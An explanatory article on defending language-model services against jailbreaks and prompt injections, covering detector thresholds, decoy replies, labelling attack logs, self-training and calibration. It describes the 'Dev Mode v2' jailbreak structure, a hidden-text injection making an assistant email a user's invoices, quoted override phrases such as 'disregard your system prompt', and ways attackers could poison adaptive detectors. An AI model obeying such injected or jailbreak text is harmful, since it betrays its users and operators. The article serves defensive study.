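# Updating Detection Thresholds and Decoys from Attack Logs in Defences against Adversarial Prompts

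## Detectors, thresholds, decoys and attack logs

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots, coding assistants and many customer-service tools run on such models. The companies that run these services train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and some users try to get around the refusals. An adversarial prompt is text written to make a language model do what its operator forbids. Training alone does not stop every such prompt, so many operators add a detector, also called a guard or guardrail. A detector is a classifier, separate from the main model, that scores prompts or replies for signs of attack.

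A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt with which a user gets a model to produce content it should refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak into an exploit, the wording that fools the model, and a payload, the harmful question. Its example is "Dev Mode v2", which topped a website's user-voted list of jailbreaks in June 2023. The prompt tells ChatGPT to play a version of itself with a fictitious developer mode switched on, and it ends with a blank for the user's harmful question. Many people can therefore use one effective exploit to ask many different questions.

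A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material that a model processes, such as a web page or file, that diverts the model from its task. Suppose an assistant is summarising a supplier's web page that contains an order, in white text on a white background, to email the user's invoices to a stranger. The attacker here is whoever wrote the page, and the user is the victim. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a set of tests for injection detectors, uses the term more widely to also include text that a user types directly.

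### The path of a prompt

One of the harmless prompts that Shire and Kim discuss asks for help with a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model) for a legal research tool. The writer wants the system prompt to resist attempts at "role-hijacking". Shire and Kim's simplest detector, which adds up weights for the words in a prompt, gave this request an injection score of 0.850. The defence acts on scores at or above a threshold, which was 0.518 for this detector, so the detector flagged the request.

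When a live service uses such a detector, prompts that score below the threshold go to the model and users get an ordinary answer. For prompts above it, the operator has several options, including refusing the request or, less severely, passing it to a safer model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes both. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. Requests that look like risky offensive hacking go to an older, less capable model, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The service blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also rerouted requests, and its *Cyber Safety* warned developers that those resembling risky security work might go to GPT-5.2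 instead.

A defence can decide in more than one step whether to answer a request. OpenAI holds some flagged requests while a further automated check runs, then either continues the reply or withholds it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds two steps into the detector itself. A linear probe, which is a simple formula computed from the main model's internal activity, scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier that needs more computation examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The first threshold can be loose because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computing time.

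Another possible response is a decoy reply, a harmless answer made to look like a successful attack or a promising lead. Someone who asks for working malware might receive plausible code that does nothing. The attacker then wastes time and has more trouble working out the detector's threshold. A refusal reveals at once that a request crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's programming interface reveals more by returning the category of the classifier that blocked it. When Anthropic made the hidden guardrails on its Fable model visible in June 2026, it warned that visible safeguards may be easier to work around, according to WinBuzzer (2026). But honest users benefit from knowing why an answer changed, and a convincing fake would serve our legal researcher badly.

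A planted decoy is a fake file, credential, service or marker string that no legitimate activity should touch, such as a false password left in a folder that an AI agent can read. If anyone tries the password, something has gone wrong, so the decoy works without a prompt score.

Finally, the operator can monitor accounts as well as individual prompts. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds can temporarily lose access to a model. If the customer is a business that sends OpenAI an identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can suspend only the user involved, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access.

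Whatever the response, the service can add an entry to its attack log, which stores the prompts, replies, scores and account data used to update the defence. The legal researcher's entry would include the text, the score of 0.850, the account and the action taken, but it would not record that the request was innocent, because nobody has established that yet. OpenAI tells its users that a safety notice does not by itself mean that they broke the rules. Similarly, anyone who later trains a detector on the log should not treat an entry by itself as proof of an attack. For customers whose contracts require OpenAI to retain none of their data, it adds blocks on individual requests, presumably because there is less to review afterwards.

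Where logs exist, defenders can run slower and better analysis than is possible in the live service. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks after the event and can outperform the live ones because no user is waiting for their results.

### Errors, drift and the base rate

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags. If it flags ten of 1,000 harmless prompts, the rate is 1%. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses, so a detector that misses five attacks in a hundred has a rate of 5%. Both rates can change even if the defence stays the same, because the attacks or the harmless traffic can change over time. This change is called drift. For example, a new jailbreak may spread through a forum in a week, or a popular new programming tool may lead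 thousands of developers to ask innocent questions about system prompts.

When attacks are rare, even a false positive rate of 1% can make most alarms false. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks, and its detector catches 950 (95%) of those attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the other 999,000 prompts produce 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of all alarms are real. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they produce 999 false alarms, and about 49% of all alarms are real.

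In general, if *b* is the share of prompts that are attacks (the base rate), *d* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

real share of alarms = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is 0.001, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny. Catching every attack instead of 95% of them would barely raise the share of flagged prompts that are real attacks, which would still be about 9% at a 1% false positive rate.

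Axelsson made the same argument in 2000 about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He supposed a site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With false alarms on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. He also concluded, from studies of control rooms in power stations and mills, that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its signals are false. By that standard, even the better of the two invented detectors would be useless to a human reviewer.

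Shire and Kim's measurements are close to the invented figures. They used two detectors that scored above 0.98 on F1, a common score out of 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. With nine harmless prompts for each injection, 89.3% and 81.3% of the alarms would be real. With 999 harmless prompts for each injection, the ratio in the invented service, those shares would fall to 7.0% and 3.8%. These shares are calculated from error rates on test data, not counted in a live service, but even a better test score would not have revealed the problem to a buyer.

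How much a false alarm matters depends on what the service does in response. A second automated check adds a short wait, whereas somebody whose account is suspended may lose a week's work. A single acceptable false positive rate makes little sense for a service that does both.

### What an update can change

A defence that learns from its log can change its threshold, its detector's weights or rules, its decoys, and how it treats an account. These changes behave quite differently, although people often speak of "updating the filter" as if they were one operation.

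An engineer can change the threshold without retraining the detector. Shire and Kim's word-weighting detector gave a score of 0.717 to a harmless question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Raising the threshold from 0.518 to 0.8 would let that question through, but also every attack that scores between those values. The legal researcher's prompt, which scored 0.850, would still be blocked. Changing the threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks without changing how the detector ranks prompts.

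Changing that order requires giving the detector new weights (the numbers learned in training) or new rules. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) kept the two operations separate. After retraining a detector on newly observed jailbreaks, they reset its threshold to match the original system's refusal rate. A fall in successful attacks could then count as evidence of better scores, because a merely stricter detector would have raised that rate.

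Reports from live services often make it harder to tell which change produced a result. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, recalibrated their thresholds and expanded their training data in the same round, and reported the combined outcome, which was extra refusals on 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 of them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a larger overhaul. The company had launched the model with nearly all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules on what the classifier should catch, generated new training data from them and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A looser threshold could have produced the same fall. Telling the two explanations apart would require the rate at which the new classifier fires on harmful material,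 but Anthropic reports only that it still "generally" does so.

Accounts of drift usually assume, as Piet and colleagues do, that the mix of prompts changes while the correct label for each prompt stays the same. When an operator overhauls its rules, the correct labels change too, so an old log entry marked "rightly blocked" may now be wrong.

A new decoy changes what an attacker gets back or can find, but not the detector's scores. A defender would switch decoys because attackers may have learned to recognise the old one.

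Account treatment changes how the service handles one customer. After a run of risky-looking requests about hacking or biology, OpenAI may apply its additional checks to everything the account sends for a while, whatever the subject. The base-rate formula gives a good reason for this. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that one prompt in ten from such accounts is an attack instead of one in a thousand. With the same detector and the same 1% false positive rate, about 91% of alarms would then be correct. This reasoning fails for prompt injections, however, because the account that sets off the alarm belongs to the victim, whose assistant read the poisoned page.

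### A fixed defence or an adaptive one

There are good reasons to leave a defence unchanged. A fixed defence gives the same prompt the same score next month, so users and auditors know what to expect. It can also be tested. Cunningham and colleagues put their final system through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and found one serious vulnerability. That result applies only to the version tested. Anthropic likewise warned that its earlier trials did not guarantee equal robustness in the classifiers it later deployed. Retraining has side effects, too. In one of Anthropic's tests, a detector retrained on new jailbreaks flagged 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9% before retraining. A fixed defence is also hard to manipulate, because nothing an attacker sends can alter it. Axelsson noted that an intruder might train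 a self-learning system to classify his activity as normal.

However, attacks change. Axelsson observed that detectors based on lists of known attacks need those lists updated frequently, and Peng and colleagues point to one of the best defences of its day, which attackers publicly broke within hours of its release. Piet and colleagues found that the share of jailbreaks missed by a detector that was never retrained rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. They assumed attackers were unaware of the detector, so this decline required no deliberate effort to beat it. A fixed defence also gives a determined attacker unlimited time to find a way past it. Retraining the main model to keep up is slow and expensive, and the main practical advantage of a separate detector is that its owner can replace it much more often.

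Both sides accept some updating, but they disagree about how fast to do it, which of the four parts to change, and how much to trust the log. They conflict most directly over speed. Anthropic's plan allows one to ten days for many adjustments to its classifiers after a new jailbreak appears, while 1,736 hours of red-teaming would take one person about 43 working weeks. A large team could finish sooner, but could hardly do that much testing for every update. An adaptive defence will therefore often run versions that nobody has attacked for very long, and the evidence has to show whether what each version gains from the log justifies that risk.

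## Labelling logged attacks

An attack log does not record which entries were really attacks, and any labelling mistake carries over into the next detector. If an engineer labelled the legal researcher's request as an attack in a training set, the next detector would be slightly more likely to flag requests from people who write secure system prompts.

### Outcomes missing from the log

A blocked prompt gets no answer, so nobody finds out whether the model would have complied. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied this kind of gap using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases him. Outcomes are therefore known only for defendants whom judges already thought safe, and a new risk score that does well on them might do badly on everyone else. In medicine, a closely related problem is called verification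 bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If only certain patients get the definitive test, doctors can misjudge the accuracy of a cheaper one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the general point that the data for judging a decision system come from the same system that people want to improve.

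Statisticians can often correct a lopsided sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of case that rarely appear in it, but only if every kind has some chance of appearing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is seldom true under selective labels, because the cases that experts find obvious never get an outcome. The problem is worse with a detector, which always blocks everything above its threshold, so no entry in the log can be weighted to represent those prompts. Lakkaraju and colleagues get round the problem by using differences between human decision-makers, but a single detector with a single threshold has no such differences.

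Unlike a court, which cannot find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, an engineer can run a blocked prompt on a private copy of the model to see how it responds. The test is imperfect because a model's replies vary from run to run and the attacker is not there to type a follow-up. For a prompt injection, the engineer would also have to recreate the web page and the tools that the assistant could use.

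Missed attacks are harder to label because the detector did not flag them. In the invented service with 1,000,000 prompts a day and a 1% false positive rate, 50 attacks a day get through among about 989,000 unflagged prompts, or about one in 20,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged prompts at random would most likely find no attacks, and could hardly tell a detector that misses 5% of attacks from one that misses half. Reading only the flagged prompts takes much less work, but it reveals only false alarms, not misses.

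### Human reviewers and automatic judges

Human reviewers can label logged attacks, but their labels depend heavily on what they are looking for. Piet and colleagues needed general-purpose jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request. They started with 2,674 distinct prompts from JailbreakHub that other researchers had already marked as jailbreaks. They used keyword filters to discard 1,036, mostly long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content, and checked the rest by hand. Only 938, about a third of the total, met their definition. The original labels were not necessarily wrong, since the collection was not designed for training detectors.

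Reviewers can also disagree about a single prompt. WildGuardTest, a public set of test prompts, includes one about translating a historical novel for a class assignment, which ends with an instruction to treat the prompt as the model's default mode, "overriding all previous requests". The test set labels it a jailbreak, but *JavelinGuard* (2025) calls that a mistake because the purpose is academic. A reviewer who judges by wording would label it differently from one who judges by purpose, and a detector trained on both reviewers' labels would learn neither rule well.

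People cannot read a million prompts a day, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human ratings of 6,642 replies (one passage of the paper says 6,442) from four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. For one judge on one model, the chance that a harmful reply scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Voting among the judges would not solve this, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

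The audit also has a selective labels problem. To save effort, people rated only replies that a fifth automatic judge had flagged, which left out all the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The four judges would surely score better on a whole log. But a defence would learn from the flagged replies, and by the paper's counts people found only 1,437 of those 6,642 harmful, or 22%. The paper's text gives 78% for that group, apparently by mistake. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

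Other comparisons are mixed. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people called 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. The totals are close, but they do not show how often the two agreed on the same reply. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two newer judges' measurements of attack success differed by about 30% on each of two models.

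Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if its instructions would not work. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, required a reply to contain harm that someone could act on, and only 3 of 40 replies that an automatic judge had called harmful met this standard. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reclassified a substantial share of the "successful jailbreaks" in four datasets because the replies were false, off topic or badly structured. It treats these changes as disagreements with the original labels, not as proven errors. For training a jailbreak detector, the looser standard seems better, since a useless recipe for poison still shows that the prompt got past the model's refusals. An operator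 who wants to estimate the damage done needs the stricter standard.

A sensible compromise is to let a judge label most entries and have people check some. Checking only the entries where the judge is unsure is risky. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a judge's average confidence and its agreement with a recheck across 12 models. It recommends that people check at least 10% of replies, including ones where the judge is confident. That advice is for safety tests of small models, and on the invented service it would mean reading 100,000 replies a day, so an operator could limit the checks to entries chosen for training.

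Human checks can also correct an overall rate. Suppose a judge labels 5% of 100,000 replies harmful, and people check a random 1,000 of all the replies. The judge had labelled 50 of these harmful, but people label only 20 harmful. The judge's rate is about three percentage points too high, so a better estimate for the whole log is 2%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines human and model-made labels to raise an alarm when a deployed model gets worse. In its tests on question answering, this raised alarms sooner, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates. The operator of a detector could watch for drift in the same way, but a corrected rate does not show which of the judge's labels are wrong, so it does not produce a clean training set.

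### Letting the detector label its own log

Self-training removes most of the human work. People label a first batch of prompts, and engineers train a detector on it. The detector then labels the next week's prompts, and engineers add these to the training set as if the labels were correct, train a new detector and repeat. This can work when attacks change gradually. A jailbreak that shares most of its wording with an older one still scores high, and once it is in the training set, the detector can learn its new phrases too. But an attack unlike earlier ones scores low, so it enters the training set labelled as harmless, and the next detector learns to miss it.

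Privacy rules kept Piet and colleagues from using a provider's own logs, so they tested the method on a substitute for live traffic, a dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. To simulate about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, they started with 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, the website with the user-voted list, and drew ten jailbreaks for each day from a pool of 76 templates. Half of the draws imitated novices, who pick whatever is popular, and half imitated experienced users, who follow trends. In the novice draws, a template's weight is its net votes. In the experienced-user draws, it is the rate at which those net votes are rising. Negative weights are set to zero, and a template's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Most of the other 900 jailbreaks came from the relabelled JailbreakHub prompts.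 They gave nearly every jailbreak in the dataset its own harmful request.

The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. To remove hidden jailbreaks, the researchers had a model answer every prompt and ran a toxicity filter on the replies. They then read about 1,200 prompts whose replies the filter had flagged and found 54 jailbreaks. A jailbreak attempt that drew a harmless reply would have stayed among the harmless prompts, so some recorded false positives could be correct detections.

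The researchers built the detector by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the first month of labelled data. Without retraining, it was missing 5.5% of attacks after nine months. Averaged over the whole period, at a fixed false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of attacks. Weekly self-training raised that to 99.7%, the same result as retraining every week on correct labels for every prompt. The researchers repeated this main comparison ten times and put the uncertainty at two percentage points for the unretrained detector and less than a tenth of a point for the retrained ones.

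The table shows the share of attacks caught in this comparison and in several less favourable set-ups.

| Initial labels and retraining | False positive rate | No retraining | Detector's own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One month, weekly | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week, weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week, monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
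| One week, every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| One month, weekly, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 1% | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, weekly, only the final layer retrained | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With only one week of initial labels, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, and retraining it every two months gained nothing. Infrequent retraining did much less harm when the detector started with a full month of labels. Monthly retraining then caught 99.7% of attacks in the last month of data, as many as weekly retraining. The researchers ran these further experiments only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point in the lower rows may be chance. But the gap between the results of training on a detector's own labels and training on correct ones is too consistent to dismiss. In the last two rows, correct labels lifted both weak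 detectors above 99%, whereas their own labels helped one slightly and made the other worse.

Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about, to save money, also backfired. At a 1% false positive rate, using only the most uncertain half of the data lowered the catch rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of the detector that was never retrained. Using only the most uncertain tenth lowered it to 96.8%. Uncertain prompts are probably the most informative for a human to label, but the detector's own labels for them are the most likely to be wrong.

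The main result may not carry over to a service where attacks are rare. Jailbreaks make up about one in six prompts in this dataset. With a catch rate of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 99.5% of the prompts that the detector labels as attacks are attacks. With the same rates, only about half would be in the invented service. Engineers would then retrain on a set of labelled attacks in which about half the prompts were innocent, even if nobody had planted misleading examples. Piet and colleagues did not test self-training under those conditions, and an operator would need to do so before relying on it.

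### Testing what a prompt does

The researchers' other method, active monitoring, labels a prompt by its effects. It relies on the fact that a general-purpose jailbreak works with many different harmful requests. OpenAI's moderation tool, which classifies text by type of harm, first checks the model's reply. Only prompts whose replies it flags go on to GPT-4o-mini, which separates the jailbreak from the harmful request and replaces the request with a blank, as in "Dev Mode v2". In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini did this correctly 95% of the time.

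The system then fills the blank with ten known harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, such as malware or self-harm. It sends the resulting prompts to a small model, Mistral-7B, and the moderation tool classifies the replies. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm works better than counting harmful replies because a prompt such as a long, violent role-play may lead the model to ignore all ten requests the system inserts and continue the story. That gives ten harmful replies but only one kind of harm. A general-purpose jailbreak should give close to ten kinds, and a template that does not work should mostly get refusals.

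At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar attacks, but worse on attacks from AutoDAN and GCG, two methods that generate jailbreaks automatically and were absent from the training data. Piet and colleagues made 1,600 prompts with AutoDAN and 1,200 with GCG, of which about three-quarters produced harmful replies. Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

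When active monitoring was used to relabel everything the self-trained detector had passed, the overall catch rate rose only from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. There was little room for improvement on familiar attacks, so the case for running both methods depends on how well they catch attacks that look new.

One error began when a user asked for a shorter version of an online profile that opened with "Professional beach bum, amateur shark wrestler". The moderation tool wrongly flagged the reply, GPT-4o-mini cut the prompt off in the middle of the first word, and the system labelled the remaining fragment a jailbreak. Mistral-7B also answers some harmful requests without any jailbreak, which can make an ordinary prompt look like an effective attack. The researchers concluded that active monitoring might be more useful to human analysts looking for new threats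 than for automatic retraining. That seems right, since an analyst would quickly see that the profile request was not an attack.

The method also can't label blocked prompts directly, because it starts from a harmful reply and a blocked prompt has none. An operator would have to run those prompts privately first. Testing on Mistral-7B shows whether a jailbreak works on that model, which may be easier to fool than the one the service runs. Jailbreaks written for a single request fail the test by design. For prompt injections, the operator would need a different test, because the harm may be an email that the assistant sends, with nothing toxic in its reply.

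### Newer attacks and real users

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were unaware of the detector, left out attacks spread over several messages, and used only prompts from 2023. An attacker who knew that a defence was retraining on its own labels would have good reason to change methods abruptly, and self-training handles abrupt changes worst. Even in 2023, the drift may have been less gradual than it appears in the dataset, because the researchers discarded each JailbreakChat template's votes from before its most popular day. The simulated attacks therefore leave out the period when a jailbreak was new and little known.

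Ten months is also a short record. Android malware has a longer one, though it is only an analogy. *LAMDA* (2025) trained four kinds of malware detector on two early years of data and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. Their performance fell sharply as the gap between training and test data grew. On another malware dataset, the change from year to year was modest. The speed of drift evidently depends a good deal on which attacks a dataset includes.

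A newer study by Tehabsim and colleagues comes closer to live traffic because it uses prompts from real chatbot users, taken from WildChat. They set the threshold of one jailbreak detector so that it would flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On real users' harmless prompts, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was protecting. A detector that labels its own log could therefore mislabel far more harmless prompts as attacks than tests on curated prompts suggest. The study's own labels are also imperfect, since an automatic process decided which WildChat prompts were harmless.

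Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, try to notice a new method of attack without knowing whether any single attack succeeded. Their system stores examples of each known method as they appear in the language model's internal activity. For a new prompt *x* and a known method *k* with *n* stored examples, it calculates

*p*ₖ(*x*) = (1 + the number of stored examples at least as far from the centre of method *k* as *x* is) / (*n* + 1).

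If only one of 99 stored examples is that far out, *p* is 0.02, and the prompt is unlikely to come from that method. For each known method, the system averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts. It then takes the smallest average, which belongs to the method that best fits those prompts. If this average is above a threshold three times in a row, the system raises an alarm. A switch from one known method to another should not set off the alarm for long, because one of the known methods will soon fit again.

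This version detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources. Another version, which uses the whole history of the stream, detected 64.8%, but old evidence can still affect it after the attacker has switched. Adding the alarms to two existing detectors sent a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the originally successful attacks to stricter review. An operator could use such alarms to decide which entries people should label first. However, Qian and colleagues start from a stream of only attack prompts, and on a live service somebody would first have to separate the attacks from harmless traffic.

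## Setting and moving the detection threshold

An operator can use a labelled log to choose a threshold. The choice depends on how likely a flagged prompt is to be an attack and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let *p* be the probability that a prompt is an attack, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the prompt is a mistake only if it is harmless, so blocking costs (1 − *p*) × c_FP on average. Letting it through costs *p* × c_FN on average. Blocking is at least as cheap when the first amount is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

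*p* ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01, so the service should block a prompt even when it has a 99% chance of being harmless. Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and gives the parallel of a bank, which can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

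The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm, so each response to a flagged prompt needs its own threshold. If the prompt goes to a second automated check, a miss might be 999 times as bad as a needless check, which gives a threshold of 0.001. If the service suspends the account, a wrongful suspension might be as bad as a miss, which raises the threshold to 0.5. The ratio also depends on the request. In Elkan's bank example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the size of the payment. By the same reasoning, a question about nerve agents should have a lower threshold than a request for a crude joke.

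The formula works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the prompts scored at 0.3 really are attacks. Raw scores often aren't calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guards built from language models tend to be overconfident and are badly calibrated under attack. Shire and Kim trained one neural detector five times, changing only the random seed, and chose the threshold that gave each version its best F1 on validation data. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the versions performed almost equally well. An operator who retrains a detector therefore can't assume that the old threshold will work as it did before.

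An operator can use labelled prompts to correct the scores. If 40 of 1,000 prompts that scored near 0.9 turn out to be attacks, the operator can read 0.9 as a probability of 0.04. Estimating low probabilities takes many labels, and a cost-based threshold often lies in that range. Among 1,000 prompts that each have a 0.01 probability of being an attack, the expected number of attacks is ten, but chance could easily produce five or fifteen.

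### When attacks become more common

Even a well-calibrated score goes out of date when the share of attacks in the traffic changes. The correction is easiest with odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*):

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

The prior odds are the odds that a prompt is an attack before anyone looks at it. If attacks rise from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, the prior odds go from 1:999 to 1:99, which multiplies them by about 10.1. A score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 10.1 gives 4.3, or a probability of about 0.81.

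The same correction changes how one should read the legal researcher's score of 0.850. Shire and Kim trained that detector with equal total weight on attacks and harmless prompts, so its scores assume that half of all prompts are attacks. If 0.850 was correct for that mix, the probability falls to about 0.6% in a service where 0.1% of prompts are attacks. At a threshold of 0.01, the request would go through. If attacks rose to 1% of traffic, the probability would be about 5.4% and the service would block the same request. (The score was probably too high even for the training mix, since this detector flags many harmless prompts about security.)

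If attacks make up 1% of traffic and the threshold is 0.01, the service would also block any prompt even slightly more suspicious than average. An operator who finds that absurd should reconsider the cost ratio, because a miss is probably not as bad as 99 outright refusals of legitimate prompts.

Elkan's proof assumes that only the base rate changes, so attacks arrive more often but look the same as before. This assumption fits poorly when a surge follows the publication of a new jailbreak. The new attacks may score very low, and the correction could leave them below the threshold while pushing many innocent prompts above it.

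The operator also has to know the new attack rate. Using the symbols of the base-rate formula, if the detector flags a share *a* of all prompts, the attack rate is

*b* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

This estimate is unreliable when attacks are rare. In the invented service, suppose harmless traffic drifts and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. An operator who still believed it was 1% would calculate that attacks had doubled to 0.2% of traffic, when they had not increased. Labelling a random sample of the alarms would reveal the error, though attackers could still distort the estimate by flooding the service with obvious attacks.

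### Holding the false positive rate steady

Another approach fixes the share of harmless prompts that the service flags, regardless of the attack rate. The operator collects recent harmless prompts, scores them, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share α score above it. With 10,000 prompts and α at 1%, 100 prompts score above the threshold.

If the next harmless prompt comes from the same mix, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 10,001, so its chance of landing above the threshold is about 1%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) sets out the general form of this argument. The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the prompts carries no information, but it does not require calibrated scores or labelled attacks. Because it uses no labelled attacks, it gives no guarantee about how many attacks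 the detector misses.

The harmless prompts used to set the threshold have to resemble the live traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 curated harmless instructions, but these thresholds failed on real traffic with more than one detector. A linear probe protecting Llama-2, for example, flagged 19.8% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. A sample of 200 is also small for a stricter target, since a threshold set to flag 1% would depend on the two highest-scoring prompts.

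Setting the threshold from live traffic requires someone to decide which prompts are harmless. If an operator uses only the prompts that the detector passed, the new threshold will be lower than the current one, because all of those prompts scored below the current threshold and 1% of them must score above the new one. Repeating this every week would add roughly one percentage point to the false alarm rate each time. Using all traffic, including attacks, causes the opposite error. In the invented service, attacks are 0.1% of prompts. If the target false alarm rate is also 0.1%, attacks could make up nearly all of the prompts above the threshold. The threshold would then rise into the range of typical attack scores, and many attacks would get through. The sample needs to include flagged prompts that a reviewer has found harmless.

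This rule lags by the time it takes to collect and label a new sample. A monitor that needs no labels can show when a new sample is due. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference set and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. The monitor correctly detected 86.8% of the changes he constructed, after about 40 prompts on average. These were easy cases, since most of the changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. On mixed traffic like that of a live service, false alarms rose 5.4-fold until he recalibrated the monitor. Changes in attacks and in harmless traffic can both set off the alarm but call for different responses, so an alarm is better used to prompt labelling than to move the threshold directly.

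### Adjusting the threshold after every prompt

An online rule adjusts the threshold slightly each time it receives a label for a harmless prompt, and leaves it unchanged when the label is for an attack. If the detector flagged the harmless prompt, the threshold rises by η(1 − α), where η is the step size and α is the target false positive rate. If the detector passed it, the threshold falls by ηα. With α at 1%, one false alarm raises the threshold as much as 99 correct passes lower it, so the movements balance when the false positive rate is 1%.

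The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After *T* harmless prompts, the threshold has moved by ηT times the difference between the actual false positive rate and α. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the rule pushes the threshold back whenever it leaves that range, so the total movement can't be much more than 1. The actual rate must therefore be within about 1 / (ηT) of α. With a step size of 0.005, this bound is 20 percentage points after 1,000 harmless prompts, which is too loose to be useful, and 0.2 points after 100,000.

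Gibbs and Candès prove a matching result for a slightly different rule, which adjusts the target error level and then sets the threshold from the distribution of recent scores. They tested it on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, with a 10% error target and the same step size of 0.005. The adaptive rule stayed close to its target on all 12 shares, while a method with a fixed error level failed badly for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis.

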